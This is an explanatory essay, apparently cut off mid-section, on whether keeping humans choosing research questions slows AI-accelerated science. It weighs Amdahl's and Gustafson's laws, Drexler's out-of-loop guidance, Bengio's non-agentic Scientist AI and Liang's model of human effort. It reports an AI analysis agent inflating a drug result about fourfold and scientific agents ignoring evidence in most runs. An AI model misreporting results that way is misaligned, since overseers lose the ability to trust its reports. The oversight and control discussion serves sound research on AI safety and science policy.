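# What it costs to keep humans choosing the questions in AI-accelerated science

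## What people do when they set the problems, and how the delay is measured

AI-accelerated science is research in which artificial intelligence systems do much of the work between a question and its answer, such as reading the literature, writing code, analysing data, searching for proofs and, with the help of robots, running experiments. The idea predates today's language models. Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the practice of science*, count Adam, a robot that worked out which genes encode certain yeast enzymes, as the first fully automated machine to discover new scientific knowledge. Newer systems cover a far wider range of tasks than Adam did. They are usually agents, which are programs that take a goal and a set of tools and carry out many steps on their own.

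People still mostly choose the question, correct the work as it proceeds and judge the result. As machines do their part faster, these human steps take up a larger share of the total time. People disagree about how much this slows discovery. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because they measure different things.

### One project, from question to accepted result

FutureHouse, a non-profit AI laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin, a system with two agents that search the literature and one, Finch, that analyses data. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Robin*, describe using it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, the leading cause of irreversible sight loss in developed countries.

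The project began when people gave Robin the name of the disease. This was only half of problem-setting, which means choosing which research question to work on and saying what would count as an answer. Robin went through 151 papers, listed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, and used a language model to rank them. The top-ranked plan was to make the cells of the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer at the back of the eye, better at phagocytosis, the process by which they swallow and digest debris. A drug would count as promising if it raised phagocytosis in cultured cells. Because people picked the goal and Robin supplied the test of success, anyone measuring how long problem-setting took has to decide first whether to include the choice of test.

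The next step was execution, which is all the work between the question and the result that machines can take over. Robin drew on about 400 more papers, proposed 30 existing drugs, wrote a report on each and ranked them.

The scientists then tested the top five. Robin had suggested feeding the cells fluorescent fragments of photoreceptors, but the laboratory used fluorescent beads because they were easier to get. Scientists also wrote the prompts for the data analysis, and Ghareeb and colleagues concede that Finch relies heavily on prompts from experts in the field. Steering means making decisions and corrections like these while the work is under way. Each one looks small but can hold up the work until somebody makes it.

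People did all of the validation, which means testing a hypothesis by experiment. Laboratory staff left the cells with each drug for an hour and with the beads for three more hours, then measured bead uptake in each cell. Finch analysed the data and Robin proposed a second round, in which the scientists tested ten more drugs. The best of them was ripasudil, which Japan had already approved for glaucoma.

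The last step is review, in which a person checks whether a result is right, answers the question asked and matters. Finch's analysis found that ripasudil raised phagocytosis 7.5-fold over the control. The human analysis also found an increase, but of 1.75-fold. This was the headline finding, and the more than fourfold difference came to light only because someone redid the work.

Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, FutureHouse's own announcement, call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". That is hard to reconcile with a project in which people named the disease, cut the list at five and swapped the test material. They also report that going from the first idea for Robin to submitting the paper took two and a half months. *Nature* published the work a year after the announcement. Some of that year may have gone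 into further experiments, since the journal version also covers tests in primary human cells, but acceptance still took several times as long as the research.

Other writers divide the research process differently. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, distinguish nine tasks: knowledge synthesis, hypothesis generation, experiment design, ethics approval, experiment execution, data analysis, interpretation, manuscript preparation and publication. *The more you automate, the less you see* sorts AI-scientist systems by four stages, from hypothesis generation to peer review, and only one of the seven systems it lists covers peer review. Neither scheme makes problem-setting a separate stage. Hebenstreit and colleagues include the choice of problem in hypothesis generation, so published figures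 on how long each stage takes don't separate out the time people spend choosing the question.

### Why people might keep the choice of question

There are two reasons to have people choose research questions, and neither has much to do with speed. The first is control. A powerful system that picks its own research goals may pursue ends that nobody specified, and a person who has to approve each question can refuse a dangerous one. Some safety researchers would go further and build AI that explains the world and answers questions but has no goals of its own. The second is that whether a question matters depends on what people want. Musslick and colleagues accept that AI can search the literature for gaps worth filling, but they add that the value of filling them depends on society's needs and on changing human circumstances, so people should arguably stay involved permanently. This argument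 would hold even if a machine chose questions faster, but it doesn't address the drawbacks of having people choose.

### Three costs that are easy to confuse

A patient waiting for a treatment cares about elapsed time, the days between the question and an accepted answer. A funding agency may care more about throughput, the number of projects that finish in a year. The head of a laboratory also has to budget money and expert time. A human step can greatly affect one of these and barely affect the others.

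Peer review is the clearest case of delay that comes mostly from waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which the process took 17 weeks and another in which reviewers spent about six hours on each review per round. If reviewers read twice as fast, the author would save about three hours per round, but if they started at once, most of the 17 weeks would disappear.

Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a robotic chemistry system that completed 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times the rate of a chemist who needs half a day for each. The gain came mainly from handling 16 samples in parallel and running around the clock. A chemist who wanted the result of one particular experiment would have seen a much smaller speedup.

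The same goes for choosing the question. If a scientist spends three days on it while the machines stand idle, the answer comes three days later. If the machines are busy with her previous question, those three days may not reduce the laboratory's yearly output at all. Her salary for the three days is the same in both cases.

### Amdahl's law

The usual tool for estimating elapsed time comes from computing. In *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967), the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors would speed up programs far less than enthusiasts hoped, because part of every program has to run one step after another. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he put that part at about 40% of the instructions in real programs, thought engineers might halve it, and doubted they would ever cut it to a third.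 Halving it would limit the speedup to five times, and cutting it to a third would limit it to 7.5 times. He therefore concluded that the maximum lay between five and seven.

The general rule now bears his name:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here S is the speed-up of the whole project, the time it took before divided by the time it takes now. p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is the number of times faster that part becomes. The remaining fraction, 1 − p, is for work that stays at its old speed, and it is the human share when people do that work. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches its upper limit, 1/(1 − p).

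Suppose a project takes 100 working days, of which problem-setting takes three, review five and execution 92. These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and the project involves no steering or slow laboratory work. If humans do the problem-setting and review, p is 0.92. If execution becomes ten times faster, its 92 days shrink to 9.2, the project takes 17.2 days, and the speed-up is 5.8. The right-hand column below shows the results if machines also do the review and speed it up by the same factor as execution.

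| Execution becomes | Problem-setting and review stay human | Only problem-setting stays human |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 17.2 days (speed-up 5.8) | 12.7 days (7.9) |
| 100 times faster | 8.92 days (11.2) | 3.97 days (25.2) |
| instantaneous | 8 days (12.5) | 3 days (33) |

Problem-setting takes three days in every cell of the table. In the middle column, its share of the project rises from 3% at the old speed to 17% when execution is ten times faster and 34% when it is a hundred times faster. At a hundred times the old speed, it is accurate to say either that human choice takes three days or that it takes a third of the project.

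The slow part in the formula need not be human. Hebenstreit and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to an imagined 36-month biomedical project, three months of which go to biological processes that can't be sped up. If thinking and writing become 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup. The three fixed months rise from 8% of the total to 83%. In this model, the time people take to decide is never part of the fixed time, so only biology limits the overall speedup.

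Estimates of p, the share of a project that AI could speed up, differ widely. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that literature review and hypothesis generation make up 5% of a project, so making them 100 times faster shortens the whole by less than 5%. But when Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers to break down the time spent on a project each had led, cognitive tasks took up 73% of an average of 72 months. Much of the gap arises because Hebenstreit and colleagues count everything except running the experiments. That includes the months a manuscript spends at a journal, which AI can shorten only if journals change how they work.

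### What the law takes for granted

Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed split between serial and parallel work. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that modern computers no longer meet, and research may not meet it either. Faster machines may produce more results for people to check. If review in the invented project grew from five days to ten, the ceiling would fall from 12.5 to 7.7. But AI might also help people choose questions and check results. If that halved the eight human days, the ceiling would rise from 12.5 to 25.

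The formula also assumes that the steps happen in sequence, but in real work they overlap. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) separates three times in chip design: the time to produce a candidate design, the time to build the case for accepting it and the time to commit it to hardware. It notes that these overlap but advance at different rates. Hebenstreit and colleagues admit that their own model ignores both colleagues who work in parallel and idle time and delays. They believe that these two omissions partly cancel out, but they offer no measurement of this.

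Overlapping projects mainly affects throughput. Suppose one scientist works 250 days a year and execution is ten times faster. If she finishes each invented project before starting the next, at 17.2 days apiece, she completes about 14 a year. If she sets new questions while the machines work on earlier ones, she can complete about 31, because each project needs only eight days of her time. Each project still takes at least 17.2 days, and hiring a second scientist would double the yearly count without shortening that time.

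Amdahl's law measures how much faster a fixed amount of work gets done, but a laboratory with faster tools may instead take on a bigger problem. If it still spends 100 days, eight of them on human work, and execution runs ten times faster, the other 92 days now yield what used to take 920. The speed-up is then (1 − p) + ps, where p is the share of time spent on execution and s is how many times faster execution runs. That gives about 9.3 here and 92 when execution is a hundred times faster, and it keeps rising without limit. This is Gustafson's law. Liang (2026), who applies Amdahl's reasoning to human judgment in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, acknowledges it as the counterpoint but thinks that it helps with routine problems and not with exploration at the frontier. The calculation also assumes that a problem ten times as large still takes only three days to frame and five to check.

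Some people think human direction causes little delay, because choosing a question takes little time compared with answering it, and people can do it while machines work on something else. Others reply that every new piece of research still needs some human judgment, however fast the execution, and that this limits the overall speed. A third view is that experiments, computing power and institutions set the pace anyway, so giving the human step to a machine would bring most answers hardly any sooner.

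## The case that human direction costs little

Some people argue that human direction need not slow research much, even if people decide slowly, because research needs few human decisions and machines can keep working while people make them. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his ideas about nanotechnology, worked out a detailed version of this view. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk at a London conference, Drexler (2018) described AI research as a set of narrow technical tasks that machines will take over piece by piece. He expects people to supply insights at higher and higher levels, machines to turn those insights into working systems faster and faster, and research eventually to need fewer human insights. He calls the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. His 2019 technical report on CAIS directly addresses the question of delay.

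### Keeping people out of the inner loop

Drexler divides human involvement in research into participation, guidance and monitoring. Suppose a company has machines that repeatedly propose a change to how it trains AI models, test the change and keep it if it works. A researcher who has to approve each change before the next test is participating, and the machines sit idle while she reads. If she instead sets a goal of lower memory use, reviews the results every few weeks and revises the goal, she is guiding. A colleague who watches where the computing power goes and what the new models can do, so that he can step in if something looks dangerous, is monitoring. Drexler accepts that participation can cause delay but considers it optional. He places guidance and monitoring outside the loop of proposing and testing, where neither has to hold it up.

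Guidance can work like this because the machines can continue without human approval. The researcher's assessments help train the systems that do the research, or help the systems that allocate resources favour more productive lines of work. The research loop runs on the latest assessment until a new one arrives.

Participation corresponds to steering in the invented project. Guidance covers both problem-setting and review, because Drexler counts assessing the results as part of guidance. A loop can continue without waiting for its reviewer only if the next step can use unchecked results. That is plausible for a training method, since a quick test shows whether the new method beats the old one. It is less plausible for Robin's drug search, where an inflated result in one round of experiments could distort the choice of drugs for the next.

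Drexler similarly limits his claim to basic AI technology, such as algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the world until somebody builds an application with it. He expects many applications to need extensive human involvement. He points out that in biomedical research, laws and institutional rules already require people to oversee clinical work and experiments on living subjects, so oversight is part of the task.

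For AI that improves AI, it matters a great deal whether people act inside the research loop or outside it. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time each cycle of the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. That can't happen if a person has to act in every cycle, because no cycle can be shorter than the time she takes, though growth could still be faster than exponential. A person outside the loop sets no such limit.

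Moving her outside the loop doesn't eliminate her thinking time, though. Suppose one cycle took ten days at the old speed and now takes a tenth of a day, and she needs three days to rethink the objective. If the loop waits for her, the work is delayed by three days. If it doesn't wait, it runs 30 cycles under the old objective, and the new objective may make some or all of that work useless. Faster machines put more cycles at risk. When objectives rarely change, little work is wasted, and Drexler's arrangement delivers almost everything he claims for it.

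### Direction as part of the product

Drexler argues that human oversight adds value in engineering design. He sketches a layered design system. The top layer talks with the client in ordinary language, the next turns the conversation into formal specifications, and the core repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. Suppose a client spends an hour looking at early designs for a pump and realises that she would pay more for a quieter one. Her review delays the pump by an hour, but she gets one that suits her better.

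This is a good reason to keep the hour, but the hour still counts toward the human share in Amdahl's formula, whatever its effect on the design. Drexler also warns that oversight can fail, because people sometimes approve of things that turn out to harm them.

He suggests several ways to get more out of each hour. Systems could learn from news, history and law what people tend to approve of, and consult a person only when they predict that she would be concerned and are unsure whether she would approve. One user's correction could improve every copy of a system. These methods would reduce the number of human decisions for a given amount of work, but the saving depends on the system recognising when to ask, because one that is confidently wrong would carry on without asking.

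Letting people choose among finished options also saves time. In his talk, Drexler deliberately picks a hard case, military planning. Planning systems would show commanders several strategies with different trade-offs between the effect on the enemy, civilian deaths and international opinion, and the commanders would have time to choose because strategy unfolds relatively slowly. He adds that competition gives rivals little reason to hand such choices to machines, though even the sympathetic *Summary of Eric Drexler's work on reframing AI safety* treats this claim with scepticism. A scientist who picks from a ranked list of questions would likewise need less time than one who has to come up with them.

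### A scientist that does not act

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) reach a similar division of labour out of concern for safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, they propose Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. They say it could help human scientists "dramatically accelerate scientific progress", including in healthcare.

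The research cycle they describe starts with data. The system generates competing theories that might explain the data, gives each a probability, and proposes experiments whose outcomes would do much to settle which theory is right. To find such experiments, it would draw a candidate experiment and a theory, simulate the outcome the theory predicts, and calculate how much that outcome would reveal. It would repeat this many times to train a second model that proposes informative experiments directly. People then carry out or simulate the experiments, and the new data start the next cycle. The system therefore chooses many of the small questions, while people choose the field and do the laboratory work.

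In this account, Bengio and colleagues give no figure for the acceleration and don't estimate how much speed research would lose by using a Scientist AI instead of an agent. Researchers in Hebenstreit and colleagues' study attributed 73% of project time to cognitive tasks, which allows a rough guess. If a Scientist AI did all of those tasks instantly and people ran the experiments at the old pace, research would go 3.7 times faster. An agent that had to wait for the same experiments would face the same limit. Giving up agency may therefore slow research only slightly where people run the laboratory. The loss could be much larger in fields such as machine learning, where an agent can start its own experiments on a computer and read the results minutes later.

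A later version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), allows some agency. Any agency the system needs, for creative thought for instance, goes into explicit code around the model that people can audit. The model estimates the harm each proposed action might do, and the system withholds actions whose estimated harm is above a set threshold. This check takes computing time but very little human time. Training also never rewards the model for the consequences of its own answers, though people who observe those consequences can add them to the data for a later training run. This may slow the model's learning, but the paper's formal arguments concern safety and accuracy and do not address the pace of research.

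Some commenters on AI safety forums think the proposal gives up too much. One argues that actively seeking information is usually the best way to do science, so a laboratory that forbids its AI to explore will fall behind those that allow it. The same critic says that a system that never acts can't learn what causes what without starting from causal assumptions. Another commenter replies that good assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally precede effects and people usually describe causes correctly. The objection about causes is also weaker once people run the proposed experiments, because the system then learns from interventions even though it performs none. The objection about exploration still applies, since every intervention has to wait for a person to carry it out.

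### One question can start a lot of work

Drexler and Bengio both rely on the idea that a person makes a few decisions and a great deal of work follows from each. For example, people gave Robin the name of a disease, and it went through about 550 papers and proposed 30 drugs. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey of autonomous research systems, describes the scientist's job as changing "from executor to strategist". The scientist sets goals, agents pursue parts of them, and one laboratory may coordinate many agents. The survey doesn't measure how much time the scientist's new role takes.

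In the invented project, three days of choosing the question lead to 92 days of execution, or about 31 days of execution for each day spent on the question. If the same three days led to 920 days, the ratio would be about 307. Whether that counts as a speed-up depends on a point that John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, raised against Amdahl. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), he reported speed-ups between 1,016 and 1,021 for three programs running on 1,024 processors, which calculated stresses in a beam, waves on a surface and unstable fluid flow. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, for which Amdahl's formula predicts speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200.

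Gustafson explained the gap by observing that people with a more powerful computer run a larger problem, with a finer grid or more time steps, sized to finish in an acceptable time. In his programs, the parallel work grew with the number of processors, while serial steps such as program loading did not. He credited a colleague, E. Barsis, with the formula now called Gustafson's law. The earlier example of a laboratory that fills its 100 days with a bigger problem uses this formula, whose shares are fractions of time on the new, faster system.

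A laboratory could also scale up the work and still finish early. If the same eight human days launched 920 days of execution, and machines did it 100 times faster, execution would take 9.2 days and the whole project 17.2 days. At the old speed the project would have taken 928 days, so the speed-up is about 54, compared with 11 for the original project with the same machines and human days. Gustafson's formula gives the same answer, since human work fills 46.5% of the 17.2 days and execution 53.5%, and 0.465 + 0.535 × 100 is about 54.

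According to *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, the two laws seem to conflict because each formula defines the serial share differently. Amdahl's share refers to time at the old speed, so putting the 46.5% into his formula wrongly gives a speed-up of about 2. At the old speed the human share is eight days out of 928, or 0.9%, and Amdahl's formula then gives 54, as Gustafson's does. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* contains the general conversion between the two. Since both laws give the same result, the real dispute is whether the human share stays at 8% or shrinks as projects grow.

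The original answer would have arrived after 8.92 days, and the larger project takes almost twice as long, so the 54 doesn't mean that anyone gets that answer sooner. Far more work goes into each answer, which may or may not make the answer much better. If Robin had proposed 300 drugs instead of 30, most of the extra 270 would have been weaker candidates, assuming its ranking was any good.

### When eight human days are not enough

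Gustafson's result holds only if the serial part grows slowly or not at all as the problem grows, as HPCwire points out. For research, this requires that people can state the question in advance, don't need to change it as results come in, and can check a large result as quickly as a small one. The table shows how the speed-up of 54 changes when some of these conditions fail. Each row compares the project with the same project at the old speed, including the extra human work.

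| 920 days of execution, done 100 times faster | Human days | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work stays the same | 8 | 17.2 | 54 |
| Review doubles | 13 | 22.2 | 42 |
| Ten one-day pauses for steering | 18 | 27.2 | 34 |
| Review grows tenfold | 53 | 62.2 | 16 |

Some questions are easy to state in advance and don't change during the search for an answer. A mathematician can write down a theorem and ask for a proof, and an engineer can ask for a training method that reaches a given accuracy with less computing. Other work is harder to specify in advance. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo argues against Drexler that many complex tasks don't split neatly into parts. He gives the example of writing that essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and update it as he went. Similarly, a scientist who works out what she is looking for as she reads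 can't state the question first and then delegate the reading.

Human direction can take little time if the machine proposes the plan and the scientist only checks that it makes sense. But if she can't improve on the plan, she is no longer choosing much, and her role is close to holding a veto. She then saves time partly because she is directing less of the work.

Shifting goals cause a different difficulty. Suppose ten decisions are spread evenly over the 920 days of execution, and each takes a person one day. At the old speed, she would face a decision about every three months. At 100 times that speed, a decision would come up after every 0.9 days of work, so the machines would be idle for slightly more than half of the execution phase. They could guess her answer and continue, as in Drexler's loop, but might have to discard work.

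Review reduces the speed-up most when it grows in proportion to the work. In the table the speed-up then falls to 16, and with execution 100 times faster it can never exceed 16.4, however far the laboratory scales up. The case therefore depends on review that machines can do, or that people can do by sampling. Drexler describes one route in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He expects AI to write software together with a formal proof that it works, which a computer can check. That would remove much of the work of deciding whether a result is right, but people would still have to judge whether it answers their question and whether it matters.

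The quality of the human days could also change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems weakens the skills people need to oversee them. If they are right, a scientist might still spend three days on the question and five on the review, and do both worse each year. Their position paper doesn't estimate how fast this happens. They want developers to design agents, and organisations to set up working practices, that exercise overseers' judgment and maintain their skills. This practice would take some of the time that automation saves.

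## The case that human judgment limits the speed of research

Gustafson's way around Amdahl's limit requires human work to stay roughly constant as a project grows, but Liang argues that human work grows with the project if there is any novelty in it. Someone who gives an AI twice as much to do will spend about twice as long explaining, checking and correcting. A better AI shortens these tasks, but the time they take still grows in proportion to the amount of work.

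If human work grows in step with the invented project, scaling up no longer raises the speed-up from 11 to 54. The larger project then needs 80 human days for its 920 days of execution. With machines 100 times faster, it takes 89.2 days instead of 1,000, a speed-up of 11.2, which is the same as for the small project and for any larger one.

### Counting the decisions

Liang treats a task as a list of E decisions. In a data analysis, these might include which patients to exclude, what to do about missing values and which statistical test to run. The AI's training lets it guess most of what the person wants. Liang defines the task's novelty, ν (nu), as the share the AI can't guess. A routine task has a ν near 0, and a task unlike anything in the AI's training has a ν near 1.

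Human effort, H, is the sum of four kinds of work. The person specifies what she wants wherever the AI can't guess, which takes νE units of effort if each explanation takes one unit. She also checks at least a fixed fraction of the output, corrects errors, and breaks the task into pieces the AI can handle.

The estimate of how often a person must correct the AI assumes that each decision moves the work slightly away from what she intended, in a random direction. The typical distance from her intent then grows with the square root of the number of decisions. If each decision is off by about σ and she tolerates an error of δ, she has to step in about every δ²/σ² decisions. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 1, she steps in every 100 decisions, so a task of 1,000 decisions needs ten interventions and one of 10,000 needs 100.

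All four kinds of work therefore grow in proportion to E:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The three constants c are the effort per decision needed for verifying, correcting and decomposing. Better AI makes the bracket smaller, but human effort H stops growing with the task only if all four terms in the bracket are zero. Liang concludes that either the AI does the whole job alone or human effort rises in proportion to the size of the job.

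Liang calls the addition "essentially bookkeeping" and says that the model assumes linear growth more than it derives it. The same is true of the simulations. Liang ran tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, 50 times for each setting. In most runs the AI gets 95% of routine decisions right, but only 30% of novel ones, even after the person has explained them. Correcting an error takes two units. The stronger AI in the last row gets 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right, and catches 80% of its own mistakes.

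| Share the AI can't guess (ν) | Specifying | Verifying | Correcting | Simulated H/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.377 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.841 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.990 |
| 0.3, stronger AI | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.360 |

We can calculate the three middle columns from Liang's settings alone, and they add up to the simulated totals almost exactly. The simulation does the same multiplication with random noise added, so we can't use it to learn whether real research behaves this way.

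With ν at 0.3, the stronger AI reduces the human work of correcting from 0.49 units per decision to 0.04. Specifying stays at 0.30, so it now makes up more than four-fifths of the human work. If the model is roughly right, better AI mostly removes the work of correcting, and people still have to specify what they want.

The effort of specifying a task shrinks only if the AI gets better at guessing what the person wants. In a separate calculation that leaves out correction, an AI that infers 99% of what the person wants brings H/E down to 0.060, of which 0.05 is verifying. Human effort still doubles when the task doubles, but it is about a seventeenth of what it would be if the AI could guess nothing. For research speed, the size of this ratio matters at least as much as the fact that human effort grows linearly with the task.

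Liang also cites evidence from outside the model, a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on their own software projects, and AI tools made them 19% slower. Liang's explanation is that the tasks were novel to the AI, so explaining and checking took more time than the tools saved. The tools dated from early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since. An average slowdown also couldn't confirm the straight line, because it doesn't show how human time changes as tasks get longer.

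### Long tasks and small errors

Liang also argues for frequent human checks using a calculation borrowed from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. If each step of a 100-step task succeeds 99% of the time, and any failure ruins the result, the whole task has a 36.6% chance of success (0.99 to the power 100). At 95% per step, the chance is 0.6%. To have at least an 80% chance of success between checks, a person has to check about every 22 steps at 99% reliability and every four steps at 95%.

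Karpathy's "march of nines" holds that going from 99% to 99.9% reliability takes about as much engineering as going from 90% to 99%. Each extra nine also makes the stretch between checks about ten times longer: 22 steps at 99%, 223 at 99.9% and 2,231 at 99.99%. A 100-step task that needs four checks along the way at 99% needs none at 99.9%. This suggests that the need for checks falls faster as AI improves than Liang infers from Karpathy's observation. The need would stay the same only if people lengthened their tasks as fast as engineers improved reliability.

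### Ten years for a century

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. Liang thinks Amdahl's law explains why the forecast is in years and not months. Suppose 90% of scientific labour is routine execution and 10% is a chain of insights, each of which depends on understanding the one before. Even if execution became instantaneous, the insights would take as long as before, so research would go at most ten times faster and a century of progress would still take at least ten years.

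The match with Amodei's forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because Liang assumes the 90% figure without citing a measurement of it. At 95%, a century of research would take five years, and at 99% it would take one.

Liang also says that a machine thinking 100 times faster than a researcher could produce a year's worth of such insights in a few days. The chain therefore limits research to a tenfold speed-up only while people do the thinking. Handing the thinking to machines would bring a large gain, provided their insights were as good as people's.

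### Questions inside questions

The model treats every decision as independent, but in research one decision often settles many others. For example, choosing to study a particular protein largely determines which papers to read and which laboratory tests to run. Liang accepts that this could cut the work of specifying by a large factor, but expects that work to keep growing almost in proportion to the size of the task.

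That depends on how the decisions branch. Suppose each decision raises ten smaller ones, through three rounds of branching, for 1,111 decisions in all. Suppose also that whenever the person makes a decision, she must make two of the ten that follow, and the AI makes all the others. She makes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decisions. With one more round, the project has 11,111 decisions and she makes 31, so the project has grown about tenfold while her work has only about doubled. The model predicts that no such middle ground exists, and Liang identifies this as the prediction most likely to be wrong.

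A researcher's work grows with the project if the AI's own choices keep producing surprises that need a person. If she has to settle one decision in ten at every level, including the levels under choices the AI made, a project ten times larger gives her about ten times as much work. A laboratory could find out whether this is happening by recording how often its agents need help and how far below the original question the need arises.

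The person's work would also stop growing in proportion to the task if the AI learned about her as it went. Liang assumes that the AI understands her no better at the end of a task than at the start. If instead the first decision certainly needed her, the tenth had a one in ten chance of needing her and the thousandth a one in a thousand chance, she would specify about 7.5 decisions in a task of 1,000 and about 14 in a task of a million. Liang considers this the most likely way for the framework to eventually fail, but says that no current system learns this way. Agents accumulate text as they work, but their weights stay the same. Learning would not by itself reduce the work of verifying, either. At 0.05 units per decision, verifying would take 50 units in the task of 1,000, nearly seven times the work of specifying.

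### When a machine can keep score

Computer tests and formal proofs can take over much of the verifying. With ν at 0.8, Liang's formula gives 0.87 units of human effort per decision when a machine can check nothing and 0.18 when it can check everything. Liang still has human effort growing linearly with the task, because ruling out a wrong answer doesn't identify the right one. But an AI with a reliable test can try many answers and keep the best. Liang later accepts that human effort doesn't grow with the task when someone can state the whole objective and a machine can score it, as with the protein-structure program AlphaFold.

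Karpathy's experiment belongs to this class of problem. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy left a coding agent alone for two days to improve the training of a small language model. It ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that shortened training. They also cut training time by 11% on a larger but still fairly small model. The agent worked on about 630 lines of code, with one number to improve, a fixed time limit for each experiment and a text file of instructions on what to do, what to leave alone and when to stop.

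Andrej Karpathy argues that people are slowing AI research down. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* quotes him telling researchers that "you have to remove yourself as the bottleneck". He reached this conclusion after an agent found, in a single night, adjustments to a training setup that he had missed in months of tuning it by hand. He limits the advice to areas with objective measures of success and expects slower gains in "softer" ones.

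Putting a person inside the loop would have slowed Karpathy's setup. His agent ran 700 experiments in two days, or about one every four minutes. If somebody had spent five minutes approving each change while the agent waited, the approvals alone would have taken 58 hours, longer than the whole run. This calculation is hypothetical, because Karpathy didn't run a version with approvals.

He removed steering but still set the problem, picking the model, the measure and the limits once, before the 700 experiments began. His result therefore supports Drexler's claim that people can direct research from outside the loop with little effort as much as it supports the claim that people are a bottleneck. The two views agree about tasks like this one, where a numerical measure can replace a person's judgment in every experiment.

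Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that large AI laboratories have used for years to tune models automatically. He replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can search the internet. If the critics are right, this kind of work was automated years ago, and most AI research was not automated in the same way because it had no single number to optimise.

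Liang doubts that many goals are as complete as they look. Suppose someone asks an AI to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The goal is a single number, but they may object when they find that the app is legally dubious or will collapse after six months. They didn't know they had these preferences until they saw the proposal. A researcher who asks only for faster training could likewise discover that she cares how a change affects the model's performance on rare languages. Each preference discovered this way is one more thing a person has to specify.

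### Judgments that have to come in order

H counts hours of human work, and several people can share those. Liang therefore has a separate model for elapsed time, in which n people divide the work but each has to keep up with what the others produce:

T(n) = cE/n + (β + γτ)n

Here c is the human work per decision, β is the work of coordinating with each colleague, γ is the work of fitting the colleagues' output together, and τ is how much AI multiplies that output. For a task of 5,000 decisions without AI, Liang's values make the fastest team 100 people, who finish in 100 units of time. When AI cuts the human work per decision tenfold and raises output tenfold, the fastest team shrinks to 18 people, who finish in about 55 units. One person working alone would get nearly the full tenfold gain, but the fastest team gets less than twofold because each member must absorb ten times as much output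 from each colleague. Liang chose the values for illustration, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Adding people cannot speed up a series of judgments when each depends on the result of the one before. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes natural science this way. Scientists choose the problem before any agent starts. After that, each question depends on earlier answers, and the aims also shift over weeks or months.

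The paper's running example is the search for solid materials that carry ions inside a battery. A program can propose materials with any property a scientist names, but she has to decide whether conductivity, stability or ease of manufacture is currently holding batteries back. If the program predicts high conductivity, she asks whether the simulation's assumptions inflated the figure. If a laboratory test then contradicts the prediction, she may change her mind about what the material is doing, and so about what to look for next. She couldn't have written these decisions down at the start.

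*Agentic AI Scientists* doesn't model speed, because its subject is whether machines can do without people. But the effect of human judgment on speed follows from how the decisions depend on one another. If a project needs twelve judgments that take a day each, and each depends on the one before, they take twelve days however many people or machines the laboratory has. If the judgments are independent, twelve people can make them in one day. The delay therefore depends on the longest chain of dependent judgments, which might be short even in a project with thousands of decisions.

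An agent could shorten the chain by making the judgments itself. The paper gives a reason to doubt that this would work well, citing an evaluation by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and changed their beliefs after a refutation in only 26%. A scientist who let such agents continue unsupervised would save time but risk having them do useless work. These figures describe only the agents tested, though, and the paper predicts that human involvement will recede wherever developers fix these weaknesses.

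It also makes an exception for mathematics, where a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, can accept a proof or report the error in seconds. In the battery example, a single quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and only roughly indicates whether a material is stable, and making the material can take months.

How much human judgment slows research depends on how quickly results arrive and how hard they are to interpret. Agents need fewer human judgments when a machine can check an answer in seconds, and a scientist can do much of her thinking while a months-long experiment runs. Her judgment is most likely to delay research when results arrive quickly but take an expert to interpret, as in much of machine learning research and in simulation work without a single measure of success.

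### Can more execution make up for weaker direction?

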